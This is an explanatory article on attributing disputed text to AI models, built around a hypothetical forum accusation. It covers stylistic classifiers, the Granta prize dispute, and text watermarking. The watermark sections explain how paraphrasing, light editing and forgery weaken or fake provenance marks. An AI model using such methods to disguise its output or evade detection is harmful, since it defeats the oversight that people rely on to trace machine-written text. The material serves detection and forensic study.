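A method that must choose from a fixed list of models will attribute a text to one of them even when the true source is not on the list. Sun and colleagues left Grok out of their classifier's training data, and the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Ko and colleagues found the same problem with a version of ATLAS that covered only GPT, Claude and Gemini. It attributed 92.2% of texts by the newer Grok-4.7 to GPT. They also checked whether any of the three imitations predicted each text better than the unadapted model did. At least one did for 99.8% of the Grok-4.7 texts, so this check almost never revealed that the true source was missing.

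An examiner can instead use a method that is allowed to give no answer. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), Bitton, Bitton and Nisan of the detection company Copyleaks trained three different classifiers on texts from four model families and accepted a result only if all three agreed. The method gave no answer for about 1% of texts from those families, 99.3% of texts by Microsoft's phi-4 and all texts by Grok-1. Giving no answer was correct for phi-4 and Grok-1, which belong to none of the four families, but the method may not work as well on other outside models, especially those trained on the output of one of the four.

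The false-attribution rate was 0.04% when all three classifiers had to agree, compared with 0.22% to 0.78% for the individual classifiers. If their errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been below 0.0001%, so the classifiers evidently tend to make the same mistakes.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which families a method confuses. ATLAS was right 74.27% of the time with new versions and domains, but it attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts to Claude. Even if it had recognised every Claude text, an answer of "Claude" would have been less than twice as likely for a text by Claude as for one by Gemini. That answer would be almost useless to the accountant if Gemini were the main alternative. If ATLAS's errors had been spread evenly over the other four families, each would have received about 6.4% of another family's texts, and any answer would have been about 12 times as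 likely for a text by the named family as for one by any other.

Benchmarks contain equal numbers of texts from each source. But on a real forum, most posts may come from people, and most AI posts from one or two popular chatbots. A benchmark's accuracy therefore doesn't give the prior odds that a particular source wrote a disputed text.

Matched prompts remove another source of error found in real cases. MAABench gave every model family the same request under the same length limit, and kept a prompt only if all five families produced acceptable answers. In a real case, the examiner doesn't know what the poster typed. If the poster asked for "an angry warning from a former client", the text may lack the chatbot's usual phrases and resemble a rival that writes more bluntly by default.

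### What an examiner would have to report

The examiner should begin by listing the candidate sources and explaining why they were chosen. To test the method on an unlisted source, the examiner can leave out one model family at a time, train the method on the rest, and report how often it attributes the omitted family's text to one of the remaining families instead of returning no match. For human samples, the examiner can use forum posts of similar length and tone from before chatbots were common, or posts with authors who can be confirmed.

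The chatbots' answers about named people should come from versions as close to March as the examiner can obtain, and should include replies to both neutral questions and requests for an accusation. If the forum removes formatting, the examiner should remove it from the comparison texts too. All answers to one prompt should go into either the training data or the test data, so that the method can't score well by matching subjects across the two sets. The examiner can also run a classifier that uses only the length of each text. If it does nearly as well as the full method, the fingerprint may come from how the examiner collected the texts.

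The report should give a table of how many texts from each source the method attributed to each family, rather than a single accuracy figure. The number of texts tested also limits how strong a claim the examiner can make. If the method attributes none of 300 human forum posts to the chatbot's family, the false-attribution rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three, so the examiner shouldn't claim from this test a likelihood ratio much above 100 for that family over a human author.

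Finally, the examiner has to calibrate the method's score. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* is a useful example because it measured calibration under new conditions and on new subjects as well as on familiar data. The examiner should also edit the comparison texts in the ways the poster might have, repeat the test, and state the ratio for the edited texts too. If the ratio for the chatbot's family is 80 on untouched answers and 5 on lightly rewritten ones, the court needs both numbers, because nobody knows how much the poster changed.

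## Why style rarely identifies the exact version

Classifiers and imitations need samples from every candidate model. A simpler test is to paste the text into a chatbot and ask which model wrote it. Desai and colleagues tried this on a large scale, and the answers were often right about the developer but hardly ever about the version.

The 34 models in their test each received the same 75 prompts, 25 each for stories, news articles and opinion pieces, and together produced 2,542 texts. Like Claude Fable 5.2, four other recent models tried to name the source of each text without web access or a list of candidates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

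| Model asked | Developer, all texts | Developer, for texts by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Developer, for texts by the other eight | Family | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
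| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

The accountant has no particular reason to ask the chatbot she suspects. Fable 5.2 recognised 99.3% of Anthropic's texts and 100% of OpenAI's and Google's, while DeepSeek's model recognised none of DeepSeek's. Her text is also much shorter than most in the test. Only 29 of the texts by the three big developers had fewer than 500 words. Fable 5.2 got all 29 right, but that is a small sample.

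### Why newer versions get older names

Twenty-four of the 34 models came out in 2026, and Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts they wrote. It was right 64% of the time for the three models released before mid-2025. By subtraction, it must have been right for about a quarter of the texts by the seven models released in between. When the best detectors missed the exact model, they tended to name an older one from the same developer.

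The likely reason is that a language model learns how other models write from its training data. Fable 5.2's knowledge ends in June 2026, so it could not have learned the habits of GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released on 29 September. The cutoff doesn't explain the case of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came out in February, but by June there was probably still little text online labelled as Sonnet 4.6's. If so, the accountant's March version may become easier to identify as more labelled text appears, even though re-prompting it becomes harder once the company has replaced it.

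Trained methods have trouble with versions they haven't seen, as ATLAS's lower accuracy on new versions showed. Even with samples from both versions, an examiner may not be able to tell them apart reliably. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* trained classifiers to distinguish pairs of Llama models, where guessing would be right half the time. The classifiers were right 61% of the time for the small and large versions of Llama 3.1, 66% for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 at the same size, and 72% for the large Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. If errors are equally common in both directions, 66% accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.

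The same researchers also made a series of very similar models. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on maths problems with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a correction to the original weights. They then applied between 5% and 100% of the correction:

new weights = original weights + α × correction

As α increased, the classifier could tell the new model from the original more reliably. But neighbouring Llama models in the series, such as those with 40% and 60% of the correction, remained almost impossible to tell apart. (Some neighbouring Qwen models were easier.) If the company made a silent update of that size after 10 March, the examiner could learn almost nothing from one 220-word text about whether it was written before or after the update.

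### From the developer to the version

Suppose the evidence makes it 98% probable that a particular developer's model wrote the text. The developer has six versions, all equally likely beforehand, and style can't separate them. The probability for each is

0.98 / 6 ≈ 16%

Better evidence about the developer would hardly help, since even certainty would give each version only 17%. The examiner needs evidence that favours one version over the others. If the findings are r times more probable for that version than for each of the other five, its probability is

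0.98 × r / (r + 5)

A ratio of 2, like the one for the two Llama models, raises the probability from 16% to 28%. Getting above 50% takes a ratio of about 5.2, and reaching 95% takes about 100.

Release dates can narrow down the version more than style can. If only two of the six versions were available on 10 March, each has a probability of 49% before anyone compares their styles. If the company correctly reports that its product used only one of them that day, that version has the full 98%.

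Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon recognised about 98% of the texts by the three big developers, but this hit rate doesn't measure how often a model is right when it names a developer. In the test by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% when it answered "OpenAI", because it also gave these names to many texts by smaller developers. If the 51% is divided evenly among six versions, each has about an 8% chance of being the source. The smaller developers supplied 21 of the 34 models in the test, which is probably far more than their share of the AI text on a real forum, so such answers could be right much more often in a real case.

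The likelihood ratio avoids this problem, but it depends on which other model might have written the text. Fable 5.2 attributed none of the 674 texts by OpenAI and Google to Anthropic. By the rule of three, the false-attribution rate could still be as high as 0.45%, so an answer of "Anthropic" has a likelihood ratio of at least about 220 against those two developers. Against Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot, the same answer is almost no evidence, because Fable 5.2 attributes nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Anthropic too.

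### When one model has learned from another

Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed to Claude at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot as the developer for 93% of the texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, but for none of those by K3.

Distillation is a plausible explanation. US agencies said in an advisory, cited by Desai and colleagues, that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported that Moonshot had run a campaign to collect Claude's output between May and July 2026, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Anthropic also reported a 17-day campaign by Zhipu in June and July, shortly before GLM-5.3 came out in August. xAI may likewise have trained Grok 4.7 on output from OpenAI's models. Elon Musk testified that xAI had "partly" distilled those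 models, and the three detectors attributed most of Grok 4.7's texts to GPT, as ATLAS did.

There is a less interesting explanation, which is that a detector that doesn't recognise a text simply names a famous developer. To check this, the researchers compared the models' styles without asking a language model. They used Burrows' Delta, a standard measure of stylistic difference, on 166 features: the frequencies of the 150 most common words, and 16 habits of punctuation, sentence length and formatting. For two models A and B,

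distance = average over all features of |z_A − z_B|

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a model's use of a feature differs from the average. Two random halves of one model's texts are about 0.2 apart, so that is roughly the smallest distance to expect. With one exception, the newest Kimi, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax models were between 0.21 and 0.24 from the nearest Claude or GPT model. Earlier models by the same developers were at least 0.27 away. The closer a model was to Claude rather than GPT, the more often the detectors called its texts Claude's (a rank correlation of 0.85). A count of words and commas can't favour a famous name, so most of these misattributions probably reflect real similarity.

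Recent models might also resemble one another because many now write in a dense style. The researchers therefore removed the part of each feature that they could predict from six measures of density and calculated the distances again. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in stories, news articles and opinion pieces. But Kimi K3's shift towards Claude was 48% as large as before this adjustment, so about half of it may come from the general trend towards dense writing.

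Fallback guesses do occur with other models. Opus 5.5 attributed 88% of the texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, but it cited far fewer of Claude's habits than it did for K3. When the detectors attributed texts by models with published weights to Claude, they usually cited little that was distinctive of Claude. The accountant could therefore get a confident answer of "Claude" either because the real source had learned from Claude or because the detector had never seen the real source.

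A model that learns from another doesn't become a perfect copy of it. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* trained classifiers on texts from three distilled models and their teachers. The classifiers told student from teacher with 75% accuracy for the Llama pair, 78% for the Gemma pair and 99.6% for the Mistral pair. An examiner who suspects the poster used Kimi K3 should therefore collect answers from that model and train a classifier on them, because asking a chatbot would probably get the answer "Claude" whether or not Claude wrote the text.

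### What editing and translation remove

A text on a forum may have lost its formatting, its opening or much of its original wording. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* measured how such losses affect a classifier that had to choose among eight models from different families, where guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The models answered 799 prompts, and GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases. The last column shows how often the classifier names a model correctly, divided by how often, on average, it gives that name to another model's text, which is (1 − accuracy)/7.

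| Change to the text | Accuracy | Average likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 31 |
| Up to 15 words cut from each end | 76.1% | 22 |
| Ends cut and formatting removed | 71.9% | 18 |
| Ends, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 67.0% | 14 |
| A third of the sentences paraphrased | 77.9% | 25 |
| Whole text paraphrased | 71.9% | 18 |
| Whole text paraphrased, then ends, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 55.9% | 9 |

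A good deal of evidence about the family therefore survives a single rewrite by another model, much of it in the choice of words. Word and character counts alone gave 80% accuracy on the original texts and 68% on the full paraphrases. Accuracy from features such as length, layout and punctuation fell from 52% to 26% when the researchers removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation.

Short extracts are much weaker evidence. After the heaviest changes in the table, 50 words from the beginning or middle of an answer gave an accuracy of about 22%, and the last 50 words gave about 27%, which correspond to ratios of only 2 to 3. The end of a chatbot's answer is apparently the most useful part to keep when quoting it.

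The request affects the classifier's accuracy even more than later editing does. The researchers trained the classifier on three collections of prompts and tested it on a fourth. It was right for 95% of answers that gave advice or argued a case, but for only 36% of rewrites of a supplied passage and 39% of texts that combined supplied notes. A model has less room for its own stylistic habits when it has to keep someone else's content. If the forum poster wrote the accusation and asked the chatbot to improve it, an accuracy of 36% would give a ratio of about 4.

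Changing the language also makes trained classifiers less accurate. One trained on English answers was right 39% of the time on Chinese answers and 35% on Persian ones. Another, trained on Persian answers, was right only 20% of the time on English ones. Asking a frontier model which model wrote a text seems to work better across languages. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 opinion pieces in seven languages other than English, including Hindi, Japanese and Polish. It named the right developer for 47% of them and the exact model for 2%, compared with 49% and 5% in English.

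In both experiments the models wrote directly in the other language, so neither covers text that a model wrote in English and someone later translated. Because translation replaces every word, it probably removes at least as much evidence as a full paraphrase does.

### The *Granta* case

The researchers knew who had written most of these texts, so they could count the mistakes. In May 2026 *Granta* had to deal with a text of disputed origin. On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, wrote on the social network Bluesky that an apparently AI-generated story had won the Commonwealth prize for the Caribbean. He had run the story through Pangram, which flagged all of it, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) describes how quickly the accusation spread. The story's author denied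 using AI.

Rausing (2026), the magazine's publisher, quoted from a long answer by Claude in a statement. Claude concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but also cited two passages, a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, as evidence against purely AI authorship. The statement did not give the version of Claude, although the value of the answer depends on it.

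Desai and colleagues later tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both available by May, correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written the prose about 84% of the time. Fable 5.2, released in November, was right 92% of the time. The 84% figure doesn't separate missed AI texts from false accusations. If the two error rates were equal, an answer of "AI" would have a likelihood ratio of about 5. That answer would raise a 10% prior probability that an AI wrote a given text to 37%.

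The same kind of answer can be much stronger evidence now. Opus 5.5 flagged 93% of texts with AI prose and 0.1% of 9,687 human documents, so it was 930 times as likely to flag a text with AI prose as a human one. A flag would therefore raise a probability of 10% to 99%. But many of the documents came from public collections, and the result was weaker on news articles from November 2026. Opus 5.5 flagged 77% of the articles that Pangram labelled AI and 3.4% of those it labelled human, a ratio of 23, which would raise 10% to only 72%. Pangram's labels may be wrong, so some of the articles that seem to have been wrongly flagged could have been AI-written.

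Desai and colleagues conclude that *Granta* was "not naive, but just a few months early". That is fair as a comment on the method, but it doesn't make the answer *Granta* received more reliable. Rausing herself suggested that the AI criticism of the Commonwealth writers might reflect bias in the AI, and a low average error rate doesn't rule out a higher one for a particular group of writers. The wording of the question also affects the error rate. When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol a bare question, it wrongly attributed the ideas to AI in 22.9% of texts whose ideas were human. Adding definitions and a request to weigh the evidence reduced this to 2.2%.

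The Commonwealth Foundation, which awards the prize, settled the matter without using an AI detector. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) explains that the foundation had concerns about artistic ownership and consent, and did not regard detectors as conclusive on their own. Its staff asked all the regional winners how they had worked and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June the foundation announced that it was satisfied that the winners had not used AI to write their stories. Drafts are evidence of how a person wrote a text, so they can clear an author even when a detector flags the style of the finished text.

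### Whether attribution is impossible in principle

Before the review ended, Rausing wrote that perhaps nobody would ever know whether AI had written the story. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024) argues that it can be mathematically impossible to determine which model wrote a text, even with unlimited samples.

Identifying a model from its texts can be treated as a case of language identification in the limit, a framework that E. M. Gold introduced in 1967. A "language" here is the set of all texts a model can produce. An investigator sees an endless series of texts from one model, and every text the model can produce appears at least once. After each text, the investigator guesses which model is the source, and succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on the right one. The method has to work for every possible order of the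 texts.

If there are infinitely many possible models, it may be impossible to identify the one that wrote a set of texts. Suppose one model can write rows of x's of any length, and for every number k another model can write only rows of up to k x's. After seeing rows of up to 50 x's, an investigator can't know whether longer ones will follow. An investigator who always guesses the smallest model that fits will never stop changing the guess if the unlimited model is writing the rows. But one who settles on the unlimited model after any finite number of rows could be wrong, because a limited model could have produced them all. Cebrian and colleagues think fine-tuning creates the same difficulty, since anyone can train a copy of a model to produce only a chosen set of texts. Giving the texts different probabilities doesn't help, because the investigator can see which texts appear but can't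 rely on how often they do.

With a finite list of candidate models, an investigator can identify the source if the models differ in what they can produce, by looking for a text that the source can write but a more limited rival can't. Real chatbots rarely differ in this way, because almost any of them can produce almost any text given the right prompt. They differ only in how likely they are to produce it.

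Cebrian and colleagues prove that with such models the investigator can fail even when there are only two candidates. In their example, both models can write a row of x's of any length. The first writes a row with an even number of x's half the time, and the second does so only one time in six. An opponent who controls the order of the texts can show the investigator one x, then two, then three and so on, whichever model is the source. Because the series is the same in both cases, no method can tell which model produced it.

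The proof is valid, but it depends on this opponent. If the rows are random draws, each even row is three times as probable from the first model as from the second, and each odd row is 0.6 times as probable. Ten rows of each kind give a likelihood ratio of

3¹⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ = 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357

in favour of the first model. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal the difference in frequencies over time. Because the outputs overlap, no sample can make the investigator certain, but twenty rows can still provide fairly strong evidence. Courts don't require certainty either.

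The accountant's text is not quite a random draw, because the poster may have asked 50 times and posted the answer that sounded least like a chatbot. An expert who treated that answer as typical would underestimate the evidence that the chatbot wrote it. If the poster instead chose the most typical answer, the expert would overestimate the evidence.

Cebrian and colleagues also argue that there are too many models to check. They counted 359 language models and 112 datasets by January 2025, and estimated the number of possible sources as

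closed models + open models × (1 + datasets)

which allows each open model to exist in its original form and in one fine-tuned form per dataset. The total exceeded 30,000 and was doubling about every six months. If all 30,000 were equally likely, the findings would need a likelihood ratio of about 30,000 for one of them just to reach 50%. But most of these variants are only possible combinations that nobody may ever have made. A forum poster is also far more likely to have used a popular chatbot than to have trained his own model.

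The computing argument is even weaker for a single text. They estimate that scoring a year of American chatbot output with every known model would take Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, about 200 years. Scoring one text of 100,000 tokens would take 1.3 seconds. The accountant's 300 tokens would take about four thousandths of a second on the same optimistic assumptions, but she would first need the weights of every model, including the closed ones.

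## How a text watermark is tested and what it proves

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider deliberately adds to a model's choice of words, unlike style, which is a by-product of training. The pattern depends on a secret number called the watermark key. Anyone who has the key can test a text for the pattern without the prompt, the seed or the model's weights. If the accountant's chatbot was already watermarking its answers on 10 March, a test with the company's key could be much stronger evidence than style. However, the test might not show which version wrote the accusation or whether the poster changed it.

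### Favouring part of the vocabulary

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first widely used scheme. Before the model writes each token, the software seeds a random number generator with the key and the preceding token, then uses it to split the vocabulary into a new green list and red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token, then turns the scores into probabilities and samples as usual.

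In the earlier example, three tokens had scores of 2, 1 and 0. If only the second token is green and δ is 2, its score rises to 3 and its probability from 24% to 71%. If the scores had been 10, 1 and 0, the second token's probability would still be below 0.1% even with the same increase. The watermark therefore changes the wording only where the top tokens have similar scores.

To test a text, the detector recreates the lists from the key and the text's own tokens, then counts the green tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists will pick a green token about γ of the time, so T tokens should include about γT green ones. If the detector counts g, the test statistic is

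z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25, the accountant's 300 tokens should include about 75 green ones if the text is unmarked. If the detector counts 110, z is 35/7.5, or about 4.7. The one-sided p-value, which is the probability that an unmarked text would score at least this high, is about 1.5 in a million. If the company scanned 10 million unmarked texts, about 15 would score that high.

Even this figure is too low, because it assumes that the count follows a bell curve. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) instead uses the binomial distribution, which is exact if the tokens are independent. The binomial gives a p-value of about 4.9 in a million for 110 green tokens, so about 49 of the 10 million texts would reach that count. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found in tests that the z formula flagged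 more unmarked texts than it should.

Repetition can produce false positives too. The same pair of tokens always gets the same result, so if the accountant's surname is green after her first name, ten mentions of her full name add ten green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each pair only once. *ByteMark* (2026) measured the effect for a similar scheme on human text. The threshold was z = 2, which 2.28% of unmarked texts should exceed. When the detector counted every repeat, 5.1% of Chinese texts and 4.0% of German ones exceeded it.

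### Keeping the model's probabilities the same on average

Adding δ makes some words more common than they would otherwise be, which can lower the quality of the text. Other schemes change only the source of the random numbers. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves look just as random, but someone who knows the digits can recognise the moves afterwards.

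Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as a knockout tournament between tokens. The software draws the competing tokens at random from the model's own probabilities. In each round, a function of the key and the last four tokens gives every competitor a 0 or a 1. The competitor with the higher number wins each match, and the software breaks ties at random. The last one left becomes the next token in the text. The researchers generally used 30 rounds. That would take about a billion competitors, but software can also calculate the outcome directly from the probabilities.

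A single round with two competitors shows why the average doesn't change. Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. If the key gives "overcast" a 1 and "grey" a 0, "overcast" wins unless both competitors are "grey", so its chance is 84%. If the numbers are reversed, it wins only when both competitors are "overcast", which happens 36% of the time. If the numbers are equal, its chance stays at 60%. The four combinations are equally likely, so its average chance is (84 + 36 + 60 + 60)/4, or 60%.

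The detector averages the 0s and 1s that the text's tokens receive across all rounds. An unmarked text should average about 0.5, and a marked one should score higher. In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, users rated marked and unmarked answers almost identically.

An older alternative uses the Gumbel-max sampling described earlier for replay, but calculates its random numbers from the key and the recent tokens. Each token in the vocabulary gets a number R between 0 and 1, and the tokens the model chooses tend to have a high R. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) over the text. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, and the distribution of the total is known, so the detector can calculate an exact p-value. With a single key, however, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme from Meta that avoids this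 by switching at random between two keys.

### Why some texts carry little signal

All these schemes work only when the model has several acceptable words to choose from. Anthropic's example of a case with no choice is a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Program code leaves less choice than ordinary prose. When Claude just corrects someone's grammar, its mark can appear only in the corrections, which may be too few to detect. So if the poster wrote the accusation and had the chatbot correct the punctuation, the test would probably find nothing.

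Short texts are harder to test because chance has more influence on a small count. In the accountant's example, 37% of the 300 tokens were green. The same share in a 75-token extract would give a z of only 2.3 and a p-value of about 1%. At 200 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of marked texts with a threshold of z = 4. Most of the texts they missed were predictable, typically because the model was reciting something it had memorised. Sander and colleagues tested marked answers in five languages, averaging 150 tokens, and detected 63.3% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

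A marked passage can also be missed in a longer document. Sander and colleagues put 400 marked tokens into Wikipedia text, and testing the whole document no longer detected them once the document was longer than about 4,000 tokens. Searching for marked sections worked even at 12,000 tokens, but failed when they split the passage into five pieces. Because such a search tests many sections, the detector has to raise its p-value to account for the extra chances of a false positive.

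Editing quickly weakens the signal. *Watermarking* (2026) set a detector's thresholds on unedited text so that it would wrongly rule out the mark in about 10% of marked texts. After edits to 15% of the text, it wrongly ruled out the mark in between 80% and 99.8% of them. A detector that could return an inconclusive result made fewer of these errors. With 40% of the text replaced, it wrongly ruled out the mark in no more than about 10% of marked texts, but it confirmed the mark in only 3.3% and was inconclusive for the rest.

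### What a hit identifies

A hit, meaning a score above the threshold, is evidence that software using a particular key chose some of the words. If a provider uses one key for all its models, a hit points to the provider but can't distinguish Opus from Haiku, or the March version from today's. A separate key for each version could identify the version, and a new key each month could date the text to a month. If the company had introduced a key in April, a hit on that key would be evidence against the poster's claim that he got the text on 10 March.

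Anthropic states that a test with its key can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point. The mark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. The test also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word, so if the poster had written the accusation in Polish and asked Claude for an English version, the English text could test clearly positive.

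A hit might also come from a different company's model. Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on marked text picks up a detectable trace of the mark. This trace helps detect distillation, but it also makes a hit weaker proof of whose model wrote a text. Before attributing a hit to the provider's model, an expert should test for the mark in answers from any other model that may have been trained on the provider's output.

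Using more keys also creates more chances for error. If the company tested the accountant's text against ten version keys at the threshold of 110 green tokens, an unmarked text would have about a one in 20,000 chance of passing at least once. If it gave each of a million accounts its own key and tested the text against all of them, about five accounts would match by chance. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proposes using some of the tokens only to show that a mark is present. The limit on false positives then no longer rises with the number of keys, although a marked text could still match the wrong account.

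### The cost of encoding a message

A provider can encode a message, such as an account number or a date, in the text itself instead of using many keys. A 16-bit message can distinguish 65,536 accounts, and a 32-bit message about 4.3 billion. But the bits share a limited number of word choices, so a longer message leaves fewer for each bit. If each token helps encode only one bit of the message, a 300-token text has about 19 tokens per bit for a 16-bit message, about nine for a 32-bit message and fewer than five for a 64-bit message.

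*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that uses every token to encode the whole message. The scheme assigns each token in the vocabulary a random 0 or 1 for every bit of the message, and favours tokens whose values match as many bits as possible. The decoder recovers each bit by a majority vote over the tokens in the text. For 32-bit and 64-bit messages, this recovered the complete message more often than earlier methods did at a similar text quality.

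Light editing still corrupted the message. The researchers tested texts of 250 to 350 tokens, each carrying a 32-bit message. After they deleted 10% of the words, the scheme got 70.7% of the bits right, where guessing would get 50%. An account number with even one wrong bit could belong to an innocent customer, and if errors in different bits are independent, the chance of getting all 32 right at that rate is about one in 66,000. After a paraphrase, accuracy fell to 50.9%.

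A majority vote produces a message even from a text that never contained one. Gloaguen and colleagues criticise earlier work for measuring accuracy only on marked texts, which hides this problem. One remedy is to reserve some bits for checking the others. With 16 check bits, a random message passes about once in 65,536 attempts, but a 32-bit message then has only 16 bits left for the account number. Another remedy is to calculate a p-value for each bit and report only the bits that pass.

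### What a p-value and a missing mark can show

The chance that the model didn't write the text depends on the detector's hit rate and the prior odds as well as the p-value. Treating a p-value of 4.9 in a million as that chance is the prosecutor's fallacy.

Suppose the detector finds 90% of marked texts like the accountant's. A hit is then about 184,000 times as likely for a marked text as for an unmarked one. If the poster's story and the other evidence already gave a 10% chance that the text was marked, a hit would raise that to more than 99.99%. But suppose the company finds the text by scanning 10 million forum posts, of which only 100 are marked. It should expect about 90 correct hits and 49 false ones, so only 65% of hits would be correct.

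The p-value also doesn't reflect how marked texts normally score. In the 200-token test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, where half the vocabulary was green, marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens and the threshold was about 128. A text with 130 green tokens would be classed as marked, but that score would be unusual for an unaltered marked text as well as for an unmarked one. Someone may have edited the text or mixed it with other writing, so an expert should compare its score with those of marked, unmarked and edited texts.

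The company may want to use a missing mark as proof that its chatbot didn't write the accusation. How much that proves depends on the detector's hit rate. If the detector finds 98.4% of marked texts of this kind, a miss would lower the probability that the chatbot wrote the accusation from 50% to about 2%. At the 63.3% that Sander and colleagues reported for shorter answers, the probability would fall only to 27%. If the poster edited 15% of the text, a miss might be almost worthless as evidence.

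These figures also assume that the chatbot marked every answer it gave on 10 March. The company would have to prove this for the version and product the poster used. A missing mark never proves that a person wrote the text, because a model that doesn't mark its text or uses another key could have written it.

### When the mark survives a change of meaning

People can remove a watermark by rewriting the text. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that no strong watermark can survive unlimited rewriting. Results for lighter paraphrasing vary widely. Feng and colleagues detected SynthID in 85% to 91% of paraphrased texts at a false-positive rate of 1%. *DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used a different paraphrasing model and reported an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.76 for SynthID.

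Someone can also forge a mark without the key. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that generative watermarks, including theirs, are vulnerable to forgery and removal. A positive result is therefore weaker evidence when someone had the skill and motive to frame a provider.

The poster might only need to edit what the chatbot wrote, rather than forge anything. Even if changing "did not steal" to "stole" removed two tokens from the text and four from the green count, z would fall only from 4.7 to 4.2. The test would still connect the text to the company, and the accountant might wrongly take that as proof that the chatbot had accused her.

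One defence is to make the mark depend on the text's meaning. An, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking*, trained a small model to choose the green list based on it. The training rewarded marks that survived a paraphrase but disappeared when someone reversed the sentiment or inserted hate speech. The table gives the AUC for telling each kind of text from unmarked text, using news-style texts and a Llama model. Higher is better in the first two rows, and lower is better in the last two.

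| Text | Green lists from the preceding token | Green lists from the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Paraphrased | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Sentiment reversed | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Hate speech inserted | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Such a mark would protect the company from some false accusations, but the altered text would look unmarked, so the mark would no longer show that the chatbot had written the rest. Each new language model needs its own training run. An and colleagues also tested few kinds of edit. Changing "did not steal" to "stole" changes a fact, which may affect the mark differently from a change of sentiment.

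*DualGuard* combines two marks that agree on harmless content and differ on malicious content. The comparison is meant to show whether the model wrote the malicious content or someone added it later, which is what the accountant needs to know. The average AUC for this distinction was 0.87, but at a false-positive rate of 5% the hit rate was only 37.5% to 52%, depending on the model and the texts. A positive result would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 8 to 10, which is useful but far weaker evidence than detecting the mark itself.

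Feng and colleagues pair a robust mark with a fragile one. The robust mark depends on the preceding token, so an edit affects it only locally. The fragile mark depends on all the preceding text, so changing one early word disrupts it from there to the end. The detector reports that the text is intact if it finds both marks, that it was tampered with if it finds only the robust one, and that it has no watermark if the robust one is missing. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector flagged between 89.5% and 100% of altered texts. None of the four older schemes tested flagged more than 23.1%.

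This would suit the accountant's case, as an "intact" verdict would support her and a "tampered" verdict would support the company. But the edits in the tests generally changed at least 5% of the text, and an edit in her case may involve only about 1%. A change in the last few words would leave most of the fragile mark in place. The verdict also wouldn't show which words someone had changed, so a corrected spelling mistake near the beginning could look the same as a reversed accusation.

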